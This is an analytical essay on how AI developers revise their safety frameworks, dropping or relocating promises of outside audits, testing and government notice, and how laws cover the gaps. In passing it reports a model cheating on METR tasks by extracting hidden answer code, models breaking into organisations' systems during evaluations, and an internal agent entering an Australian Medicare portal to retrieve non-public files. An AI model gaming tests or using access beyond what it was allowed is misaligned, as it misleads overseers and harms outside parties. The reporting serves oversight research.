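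On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signatories, had removed a promise of independent audits from its framework seventeen months earlier.

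These pledges are good evidence that promises to outsiders are easy to make. Announcing that evaluators will work inside the company takes little effort, and the company gets credit before any of them arrive. Hosting them is a greater burden, because people who work inside a company see more of its unreleased models and its mistakes than testers who get a finished model for two weeks. So the pledges don't yet show that the companies will accept that burden.

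If promises are easy both to make and to drop, developers will probably add and remove them often. A developer might remove several promises to outsiders in one revision and add as many new ones in the next year. Anyone who counted only the removals would think that outsiders were steadily being excluded, and counting only the additions would be just as misleading. A fair test has to follow every promise from one version of a framework to the next, including those that did not change.

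### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

Zhu's September 2026 study comes closest to such a test. It compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Zhu split each framework into single commitments, from firm ones with "must" to loose ones with "may", then looked for the matching passage in the next version and classed each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Commitments found only in the new version counted as additions. There were 710 commitments in total.

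Zhu then checked each material change against whatever the developer had published about the revision, to see whether someone who read only that account would learn of the change.

- **Announced** changes are those whose direction the reader would learn. Meta's changelog states that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced** changes are those where the account mentions the promise, or the type of promise, without saying which way it moved. Microsoft's note about "adjusting" its update cadence is an example.
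- **Silent** changes don't appear in the account at all. OpenAI's 2025 revision says that models fine-tuned from one below its High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, an inward-facing cut that its changelog doesn't mention.

The eight revisions with a published account contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The silent changes alone give a lenient rate of 30%. Counting partially announced changes as silent too gives a strict rate of 64% (252 of 392).

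Zhu found 306 material changes to commitments in an earlier version, and in 230 of them (75%) the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Those 230 cuts affected about 43% of the 536 earlier commitments that Zhu traced from one version to the next. This second figure is more useful for this question, and the table gives it for each revision.

| Revision | Earlier promises | Cut | Share cut | Added |
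|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 64% | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 81% | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 73% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 52% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 15% | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 22% | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 23% | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 65% | 9 |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 2% | 0 |
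| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 40% | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 2% | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% | 10 |
| All twelve | 536 | 230 | 43% | 173 |

A promise that lasted through several versions appears more than once in these totals. The count of Naver's additions is also too high, because only an English summary of its 2024 framework is public, and some promises that look new may have been in the full text.

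Three revisions, two by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, account for 133 of the 230 cuts, while Meta added five times as many promises as it cut. This concentration fits the earlier example, in which a company drops a small promise only when it is rewriting the whole framework anyway. Anthropic's version 3.0 left only nine of 69 promises materially unchanged, and in a rewrite that thorough, a promise to outsiders could be cut without being especially unpopular.

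### Which changes companies kept quiet about

On the strict reading, developers made 70% of cuts silently, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a promise. This difference is unlikely to be chance if each change is independent of the others (p = 0.022), though changes within one revision aren't really independent. Cuts were also more often silent than strengthening changes in seven of the eight revisions with an account, all except Anthropic's first.

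On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Developers mentioned the subject of 33% of improvements and 30% of cuts, but for cuts they were less likely to say whether the promise had become weaker or stronger. When Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers would know that something had changed but could easily assume that the rule was now stricter.

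Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because specialists who overlook changes should miss good and bad ones about equally. But changelog writers may describe the new measures they worked on in more detail because they are proud of them, without meaning to hide anything. Zhu doesn't claim to know their motives.

A developer can weaken even a promise to pause without announcing it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing its scaling whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, it said that if it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, and it allowed quicker substitutes for the full standard. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the changes. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment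 not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

By contrast, Anthropic explained its most controversial cut, the 2026 removal of the pause, at length, and Zhu counts it as announced. The company's account of the revision runs to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count. But 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 were unannounced on the strict reading. One dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. After such a long explanation, readers may be less inclined to look for smaller cuts that the company didn't mention.

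Press attention seems to follow what developers announce. Fortune (2025) reported two criticisms of OpenAI's revised framework, both about inward-facing promises. One was that OpenAI had made testing for the risk of political disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The other was about a clause, listed in OpenAI's changelog, that lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival.

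### How far to trust the count

Claude, Anthropic's language model, coded the changes first, and Zhu, the only human coder, settled the doubtful cases under rules Zhu had written, with the hypothesis already in mind. Other runs of Claude then repeated the work, and two different Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. These checks show whether different models apply the rules in the same way, but not whether the rules are right or whether a human expert would agree. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 cuts, so Anthropic's own model was helping to judge Anthropic more than any other company.

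The coding of how promises changed is more reliable than the coding of whether developers announced the changes. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance. The two extra models scored 0.92 against Zhu's final codes on whether a promise was kept, cut or strengthened. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

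The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops to 49% if changes are grouped by section of the document and a section counts as announced when the developer identified any change in it. Given how much the rates can shift, a difference of a few points between two kinds of promise is weak evidence that developers treat them differently.

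Zhu's rules are also slightly biased towards finding cuts, because they count mixed changes as weakened. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of cuts from 75% to 70%. Leaving out Anthropic lowers it to 67%. Cuts remain the clear majority either way, but the sample is only seven companies and twelve pairs of versions, and the companies that revise most often influence the result most.

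Zhu's totals also give every change the same weight, so removing the promise to pause training counts as much as a small change to how often a committee meets. The rival view is about how much a promise constrains a company, which a count doesn't measure. If Anthropic had cut only the pause promise and kept its other 68 promises, Zhu's method would have recorded a very small revision.

### Where promises to outsiders fall in the count

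Zhu sorted the commitments into nine categories, two of which roughly match the outward-facing kinds. Third-party involvement covers external testing, government access and audits. Disclosure covers what a company will report about its evaluations, to whom and when. The match isn't exact, since a promise to warn a government could reasonably go under either disclosure or governance. The table gives the number of material changes in each category, including additions, and, where the developer had published an account, the share of changes that were silent.

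| Category | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party involvement | 20 | 59% | 41% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 69% | 29% |
| Governance | 86 | 78% | 36% |
| Triggers and thresholds | 69 | 60% | 18% |
| Mitigation | 69 | 71% | 29% |
| Testing methods | 65 | 72% | 41% |
| Consequences of a test result | 60 | 53% | 28% |
| Security | 34 | 55% | 24% |
| Scope of testing | 30 | 46% | 25% |
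| All | 480 | 64% | 30% |

The two categories that cover promises to outsiders, third-party involvement and disclosure, together account for 67 of the 480 material changes, or 14%. Governance alone had more changes, and the category for the consequences of a test result, which includes promises to pause, had nearly as many. Most of the changes concerned how developers test their models, who makes decisions and what safeguards they use.

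The rates of silent changes don't support the main claim either. Zhu's rounded percentages imply that 39 of the 59 changes to third-party involvement and disclosure (66%) were silent on the strict reading, compared with 213 of the 333 other changes (64%). On the lenient reading, the rates are 32% and 30%. Zhu draws no conclusions from differences between categories, and third-party involvement has only 17 accounted changes, so its true rate of silent changes could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 78%.

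That complicates part of the main claim, because the loss of these promises is hard to see, but so is the loss of most others, and governance had the highest strict rate of silence in the study. The rates also leave out xAI's cuts, since the company published no accounts to check them against. One of those cuts, in August 2025, weakened a promise to have outsiders try to break its safeguards.

### The figure that would settle it

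The 14% figure is a poor measure of how often companies cut promises to outsiders because it includes additions. A company that made ten new promises to publish would raise the figure without cutting anything. The figure also doesn't account for how many promises to outsiders there were to begin with. A 14% share of the changes would be high if only 5% of a framework's promises concerned outsiders, but low if 30% did.

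Comparing the categories requires knowing what share of each category's earlier promises developers weakened or removed. Zhu doesn't report this, but has released the coding sheet, which records each commitment's category and what happened to it. Anyone with the sheet could take the promises that existed in an earlier version, group them by category, and divide the number cut in each group by the group's total. They would also have to check the governance rows for promises to notify governments. It would be best to count relocated promises separately, since some may still bind the company elsewhere.

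Until someone does this, the published totals can only show how the answer depends on the number of outward-facing promises the earlier frameworks contained. Across all categories, 230 of the 480 material changes were cuts. If the same proportion held for the 67 changes to third-party involvement and disclosure, about 32 of them were cuts. That would match the 43% average if the frameworks had contained roughly 75 promises of these two kinds. If they had contained only 50, developers would have cut 64% of them, far more than average, whereas with 100 the share would have been 32%, which is below average.

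If the rival view is right that developers add disclosure as they loosen their other limits, more of the 67 changes would be additions. If only 20 of the changes were cuts, the break-even point falls to about 47 promises. So both the number of cuts and the number of promises at risk could change the answer, and neither is in the published tables.

OpenAI weakened its promises of independent audits and outside access in the same revision, but this is little evidence of a deliberate retreat from scrutiny, because the company cut 30 of its 41 promises in that revision. If it had picked those 30 at random, there would have been a 53% chance that both of these promises were among them.

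The evidence from Anthropic's version 3.0 is no clearer. Of the three plainest promises to outsiders in version 2.2, Anthropic dropped notification, softened consultation and expanded disclosure. It therefore cut two of the three, compared with 81% of its promises overall. Three promises are far too few to compare rates, but they suggest that developers treat the three kinds of outward-facing promise differently. In both companies' largest recent revisions, disclosure expanded while promises to involve outsiders became weaker.

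## Whether the laws and agreements cover what was dropped

If laws and government testing agreements had made the promises redundant, we would expect companies to have cut them only after a matching duty existed, and to have named that duty as the reason. Outsiders would also still have roughly what the promises gave them. Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies revise their frameworks so often that some cuts would follow a new law by chance.

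### Cuts and duties in order

The table combines the dates of the main duties with the dates that Zhu gives for framework versions.

| Date | Duty or agreement | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | |
| 15 October 2024 | | Anthropic weakens its promise to pause |
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI drops independent audits and makes outside access discretionary |
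| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the EU Code | |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | |
| 20 August 2025 | | xAI weakens its promise of outside tests of its safeguards |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Microsoft halves the frequency of its framework reviews |
| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic drops notice to the US government and moves its security audits |
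| 30 June 2026 | | xAI replaces a numerical limit on dishonesty |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the EU duties | |

OpenAI made its cuts 261 days before SB 53 took effect and 109 days before the EU duties began to apply. Only its testing agreement, which OpenAI's progress report dates to August 2024, was already in place.

OpenAI may have weakened its promise of access in anticipation of regulation. The EU's AI Act had become law in August 2024, and a third draft of the Code was public by March 2025. But the Act gave no protection before it applied, and the Commission couldn't enforce it until 474 days after OpenAI weakened the promise. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until similar regulation came into force, so under their terms OpenAI made the change too early.

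xAI's August 2025 cut fits the timing better. It came 18 days after the EU duties began, and the Code covers outside evaluation. But xAI gave no reason for the change, so the law may have had nothing to do with it.

Zhu's figures show that developers cut promises at about the same rate before and after SB 53 took effect. If redundancy drove most cuts, the rate should have risen. In the six revisions before 2026, developers weakened, removed or relocated 113 of 274 earlier promises (41%). In the six since then, they did so to 117 of 262 (45%). Without Anthropic, which made the most cuts in each period, the shares are 33% and 32%. Developers also added more promises in the later period, 121 against 52, although Meta alone added 57 of the 121. These totals cover promises of every kind, so they could hide a change in how developers treated the much smaller number made to outsiders.

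### The reasons companies gave

OpenAI gave four reasons for its April 2025 revision, and none was a legal duty. It said that stronger models would need more planning, that more frequent releases called for tests it could run at scale, that the field was changing so fast that developers should share their latest thinking, and that it had learned from experience.

The need to run tests at scale may explain the cut to outside access better than any law does. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and assessments by independent third parties. Every covered model goes through the automated tests, but a deep dive happens only if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Promising outside access at every release becomes more of a burden as releases become more frequent, as one would expect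 if the main claim is right.

Microsoft cited the law when it went from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve. But SB 53 and the EU Code require only one review a year, which the six-month schedule already met, so neither required the change.

There may have been a practical reason for reviewing once a year. Any review that leads to a material change now creates legal work, because California requires the company to publish a justification and, if the company has signed the Code, it must also send the new text to the EU's AI Office within days. Annual reviews keep this work to a minimum. But developers also lengthen such intervals without a legal reason. In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing up to six months' worth of improvements to a model between comprehensive assessments, instead of three. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise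 frequent evaluations.

xAI's June 2026 revision may be another case of legal language replacing something stricter. The previous version said xAI would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. As Zhu's side-by-side texts show, the new version instead applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. That is close to the EU Code's vocabulary, and a system can fail a number more clearly than it can fail a general criterion. Again, xAI didn't explain the change.

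### Outside access, point by point

The table compares OpenAI's 2023 promise of access for outside researchers and governments with the three arrangements that might have replaced it.

| | OpenAI's promise | SB 53 | EU Code | US testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Outside researchers and governments | Nobody | Independent evaluators, and the Commission on demand | The US institute, working with its British counterpart |
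| Trigger | A model release | Release of a new or substantially modified model | A model with systemic risk, with exceptions | A major new model |
| Timing | Not stated | By release day, and only a description | Before the model goes on the market and while it is there | Before and after release |
| What the public sees | Nothing promised | How far outside evaluators took part | Summaries, where necessary | Whatever the company or the institute publishes |
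| Enforcement | None specific to the promise | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None, as the agreement is voluntary |

Among OpenAI's cuts, the strongest case for redundancy is the promise of government access, because the testing agreement is better for governments than the promise was. But OpenAI had listed the agreement as one of the ways it was meeting its voluntary commitments. If the agreement was how OpenAI kept its promise of government access, leaving it in the framework would have required no extra work.

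SB 53 does not replace the dropped commitments to independent researchers, because it only requires developers to describe any outside involvement. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it praised the use of "disclosure requirements" instead of prescriptive technical mandates. It said this would carry out the "trust but verify" approach that a group of academics and industry experts had recommended to California's governor. Disclosure lets outsiders verify developers' claims without giving them access to a model for testing.

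The EU Code comes closer, since it requires developers to give independent evaluators access. But in METR's example framework, that access is for studying the systemic risks the developer has identified. A researcher who wanted to test whether a model could identify anonymous authors from their writing style might have no claim to access, even though that capability is worth knowing about.

It is also hard to tell from public documents whether OpenAI has given evaluators this access. In the public summary of its European framework, OpenAI says only that outside input "may include independent third-party evaluators", which could mean that it uses them or that it relies on one of the Code's exceptions.

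The audits OpenAI promised have even less to replace them. An evaluator under the EU Code tests the model, whereas OpenAI's auditors were supposed to check whether the company had reported its own tests accurately. Illinois will require audits, but only from 2028, more than two and a half years after OpenAI dropped its promise.

### Warning a government about a dangerous model

Anthropic used to promise that it would tell the US government when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone had misused it.

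| | Anthropic's promise in version 2.2 | SB 53 | EU rules | US testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission, including its AI Office | The US institute |
| Trigger | A model needs more than baseline safeguards | A critical safety incident, or a summary of internal-use risk falls due | Training passes a computing threshold, or a model is about to go on the market | A major new model |
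| Timing | No deadline | 15 days for most incidents, and every three months for summaries by default | Two weeks for the threshold, and before sale for the model report | Before and after release |
| What the public sees | Nothing promised | A yearly anonymised report on incidents, from 2027 | Summaries, where necessary | Whatever the company or the institute publishes |
| Enforcement | None specific to the promise | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None, as the agreement is voluntary |

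What triggers a report affects how soon the government learns of a risk. Suppose a company finds on 1 March that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It starts using the model internally that day and plans to release it on 1 June. Under Anthropic's old promise, the company would probably have told a federal agency in March. Under SB 53, it has no incident to report because nothing has gone wrong yet, so California officials might first read about the risk in a quarterly summary at the end of May. The state must restrict those summaries to staff who need them, so federal officials might never see one.

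The European Commission might have heard about the model much earlier, perhaps before training finished, but it would have known only that the model had passed a computing threshold. It would learn of the finding about weapons when it received the model report, shortly before 1 June. The US testing institute would find out whenever the company gave it the model.

A computing threshold also covers different models. Europe requires a notice for a harmless model trained with enough computing power, and might not require one for a dangerous model trained with less. But the legal duties cover many more companies. Anthropic's promise bound only Anthropic, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework never contained an equivalent.

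The closest substitute for the old promise is in Anthropic's own policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes its models have crossed the policy's thresholds. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must explain publicly within 30 days how that model changes its risk analysis. In the example, officials could read about the model by the end of March, along with everyone else. A private notice could still give them details that would be dangerous to publish.

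In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI said it was sharing this because transparency was important, and didn't present the announcement as a legal requirement. It hadn't promised to warn the public that quickly, and none of the duties in the table requires it.

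### Where Anthropic's security audits went

Anthropic's commitment to security audits is the clearest example of a promise to involve outsiders that moved, unannounced, from a voluntary policy into a legal document. The Frontier Compliance Framework replaces the detailed plans in version 2.2 with a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and mentions penetration tests (simulated break-ins), third-party risk assessments and rehearsals for security incidents. But the passage that Zhu reproduces doesn't specify who does the reviewing, how often, or who sees the results. The match is loose enough that Zhu first classed the audits as removed, and reclassified them as relocated only after three repeat runs of the coding matched them to the new passage.

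The order of events is also a little uncertain, because Zhu could compare only the July 2026 text of the compliance framework. The changelog lists no substantive change to the security section after the first version of December 2025. If the changelog is accurate, the general statement already existed when Anthropic dropped the detailed plans two months later, as the redundancy view predicts.

SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to be vague, though. In its own compliance document, OpenAI names specific checks, including SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of time. It is easier for a regulator to find out whether a company has passed a named audit than to decide whether it tests its controls "regularly".

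### Whether binding force makes up for narrower coverage

Despite these gaps, a narrow duty that a regulator can enforce may protect people better than a broad promise that a company can withdraw. Anthropic's old text on security audits described in detail what it expected its plans to include, but it promised only to develop those plans. The new text is vague, but it is in a framework that California law requires Anthropic to follow. The attorney general could sue if Anthropic ended independent security reviews altogether, but replacing well-known experts with a cheap annual scan might still satisfy the new text. The law therefore makes some review more likely, but does less than the old plans to ensure that the review is good.

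Whether a narrower law is a worthwhile replacement for a voluntary promise depends on how reliably the company would have kept the promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the promise covers ten dangerous events and the company reports half of them, so officials hear about five. A law covers only four of the ten, and the company reports 95% of those, so officials hear about 3.8 on average, fewer than under the promise. But if the company would have reported only 30% of the ten voluntarily, officials would have heard about three, and the law would be the better source of reports.

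This is a good reason to pass the law, but a weak reason to delete the promise afterwards. In the first case, a company that kept both would report an average of 3.8 events because of the law and three of the other six because of the promise. If it deleted the promise, it would no longer report those three, and would gain only the convenience of following one set of rules.

Redundancy best explains Microsoft's longer review interval, because Microsoft itself cited the legal duty, but that promise was inward-facing. It plausibly explains the change to Anthropic's security audits, where a weaker version of the promise survives in a legal document. It is doubtful that redundancy explains the change to Anthropic's notice to the US government, since the legal duties have different triggers and Anthropic hasn't cited them as the reason. At OpenAI, the testing agreement could make the promise of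 government access redundant, but redundancy doesn't explain the loss of researcher access or independent audits, because no law in force in April 2025 required either one.

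## Whether dropping a promise changes what companies do

If a promise to outsiders affects a company's behaviour, dropping the promise should change that behaviour, but often nobody can point to a change. OpenAI weakened its promise of outside access in April 2025, and outsiders have continued to test its most important models. A sceptic could conclude that the promise never mattered.

### What an unchanged practice can mean

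Dropping a promise may not change what a company does. Some companies invite outside testers because testers find problems before customers do, and they would keep inviting them without a promise.

But a practice can also continue because something else sustains it. OpenAI has testing agreements with two governments, and the EU Code requires independent evaluation. If either keeps outside testing going, the dropped promise was only a backup, and its absence would matter if the agreements or the law lapsed.

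A promise might make no difference in ordinary years but a large difference in an emergency, and this is harder to rule out. If each year has a 5% chance of an emergency in which the promise would change what the company does, the chance of seeing no difference over three years is 86%. Someone who initially thought the promise was equally likely to work this way or to have no effect at all should, after three years with no visible difference, put the chance that it has no effect at only 54%.

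Lapses are just as easy to misread. A company that stops publishing after deleting a promise to publish might have stopped anyway, since companies also break promises that are still in force. So it helps to look at what companies did both while a promise was in force and after they removed it.

### Outside testing since April 2025

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after the revision. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR saw the model's full reasoning traces and worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI's lawyers review the report.

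The access was at least as good the following year. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, on 26 June, the day OpenAI launched a preview of it. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a risk questionnaire. It also told METR about internal incidents. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework had left all of this to OpenAI's discretion.

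Governments kept their access too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. The Next Web reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute had later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and had published its results on 28 September. Outsiders can't get such access to a product on sale, because OpenAI has to turn the protections off.

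The practice has continued, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could still legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it supports the arrangement as a way to try out methods without the friction of a formal role.

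METR's report also shows what a promise of audits could have added. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

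METR had good access to the model, but it did not check OpenAI's own scores, which was the purpose of the audits OpenAI promised in 2023. Testing therefore continued after April 2025, but the check OpenAI had dropped still seems to be missing, a difference that is easy to overlook if one counts only whether outsiders were involved.

This evidence is also limited because testers publish reports when a company invites them to test, so tests that never took place go unreported. OpenAI's weaker clause matters most for releases that the company decides don't warrant deeper testing, and there is little evidence about those. The reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 show that OpenAI kept inviting outsiders to test its flagship models, which get the most publicity.

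A company can also change what it does without changing its written commitments. In July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, which it has since resumed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the halt at the end of August. The pause was probably sensible, since Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic didn't have to amend its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop or restart the external evaluations, so someone who only compared versions of the policy would have missed the halt.

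### Missing and late system cards

Companies have a worse record on publishing reports, and the best-known lapses happened while their promises to publish were in force. Under the White House commitments of July 2023, OpenAI and Google had agreed to publish reports on all significant new models within scope. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to paying customers on 2 February 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card in mid-April, also about three weeks late.

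OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told reporters that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. The next day, it announced version 2 of its framework and said it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. On 16 April, it released o3, a more capable model, and published a system card the same day.

These cases suggest that companies' behaviour can slip even when they haven't deleted a promise. OpenAI's disclosure lapsed just before it promised more disclosure. It avoided a clear charge of breaking its word because it could decide which of its models counted as "frontier", and so which ones the promise covered. Google had a similar defence because it had labelled its release experimental, though anyone could use it.

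However, the lapses were easy to spot without inside information or a comparison of the framework's versions. Readers expect a system card on launch day, and reporters asked about the missing GPT-4.1 card almost immediately.

Both companies have since done better with their main models. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card with the preview on 26 June 2026, and in its announcement called the period before general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Google published a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but it had released its Deep Think upgrade a week earlier without a new risk evaluation.

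OpenAI's 2025 promise can't be the only reason for its improvement, because SB 53 now requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. If OpenAI deleted the promise, it would probably still publish some document with each major model. But it might leave out whatever the law doesn't require, such as detail about how it ran its tests, and readers would find that harder to notice than a missing report.

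### Whether companies kept the White House commitments

The most direct study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked at promises that were still in force. It scored the sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024, using what each had made public by the end of that year. The eight commitments were divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two people separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

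The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Even before the large framework revisions of 2025 and 2026, companies had on average shown the public only about half of what the commitments covered.

The results differ sharply between kinds of promise. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing information with the government, both for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers gave no credit for membership in the institute's consortium, because they found no evidence that companies used it to give officials non-public information.

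Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had published, so their results can't show that notification promises had no effect at fourteen companies. A company that warned officials privately and never mentioned it would score zero, the same as one that told them nothing. The study measures whether companies showed that they kept their promises, which is close to measuring compliance for public reports but not for confidential notices.

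Inward-facing promises have the same problem. The lowest-scoring commitment was security for model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well but prefer not to explain how. The paper's abstract gives the average score for this commitment as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores described in the paper can't average more than 17%.

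### What the transparency index measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their policies for whistleblowers. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices, and seven did. They gathered public information on six others themselves, with help from an AI agent, and gave every company a chance to dispute its scores.

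The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five.

The researchers had rewritten most of the test, so the lower scores don't prove that companies had retreated from disclosure. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were modified, split or merged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's own summary, explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost many points. Stanford University (2025) asked readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the averages.

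Falling participation is better evidence of a retreat. Only seven of the fourteen companies that submitted reports in 2024 did so again. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the researchers had to rely on what they could find. No company had promised these reports in its framework or recorded in a changelog that it had stopped submitting them.

A few of the indicators relate directly to the promises to outsiders. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Five named the outside parties they hired to assess risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report capabilities more often than risks for commercial reasons, since capability results help sell a model and risk results could make a company easier to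 sue.

The index scored one flagship model from each company (Gemini 2.5 for Google and o3 for OpenAI). Google isn't among the four companies that reported risks at release, which is consistent with its late model card. OpenAI is among them because o3 came with a card and GPT-4.1 wasn't scored. Scoring only flagships misses cases where a company carefully documents its best-known model but skips the others.

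The index has also changed what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues found little about how companies prevent theft of their model weights, but eight of the thirteen now explain this, partly because the index's researchers asked them to. Outside requests can therefore lead companies to disclose information without a promise, at least when the requests are specific and somebody publishes the scores.

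### What the July 2026 safety index measured

The Future of Life Institute reviewed companies' more recent practices in July 2026. It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

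| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D |

The top three companies each scored best on information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. This supports the rival view that companies cut limits on their own conduct and kept up disclosure, although a B- for sharing information is not a high grade. The institute also credited OpenAI with "diverse engagement with external testing" more than a year after the company made such testing discretionary.

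The grades depend heavily on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the approach penalises open models, which customers can fit with their own safety controls. Reviewers with other views might well have given different grades, but they would have found it harder to dispute that a company had dropped a promise to pause.

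### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

An index can't capture rare events like the one that occurred sixteen days after the evidence ended on 3 June. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

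Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from documents that Australia's government released in November. The documents show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
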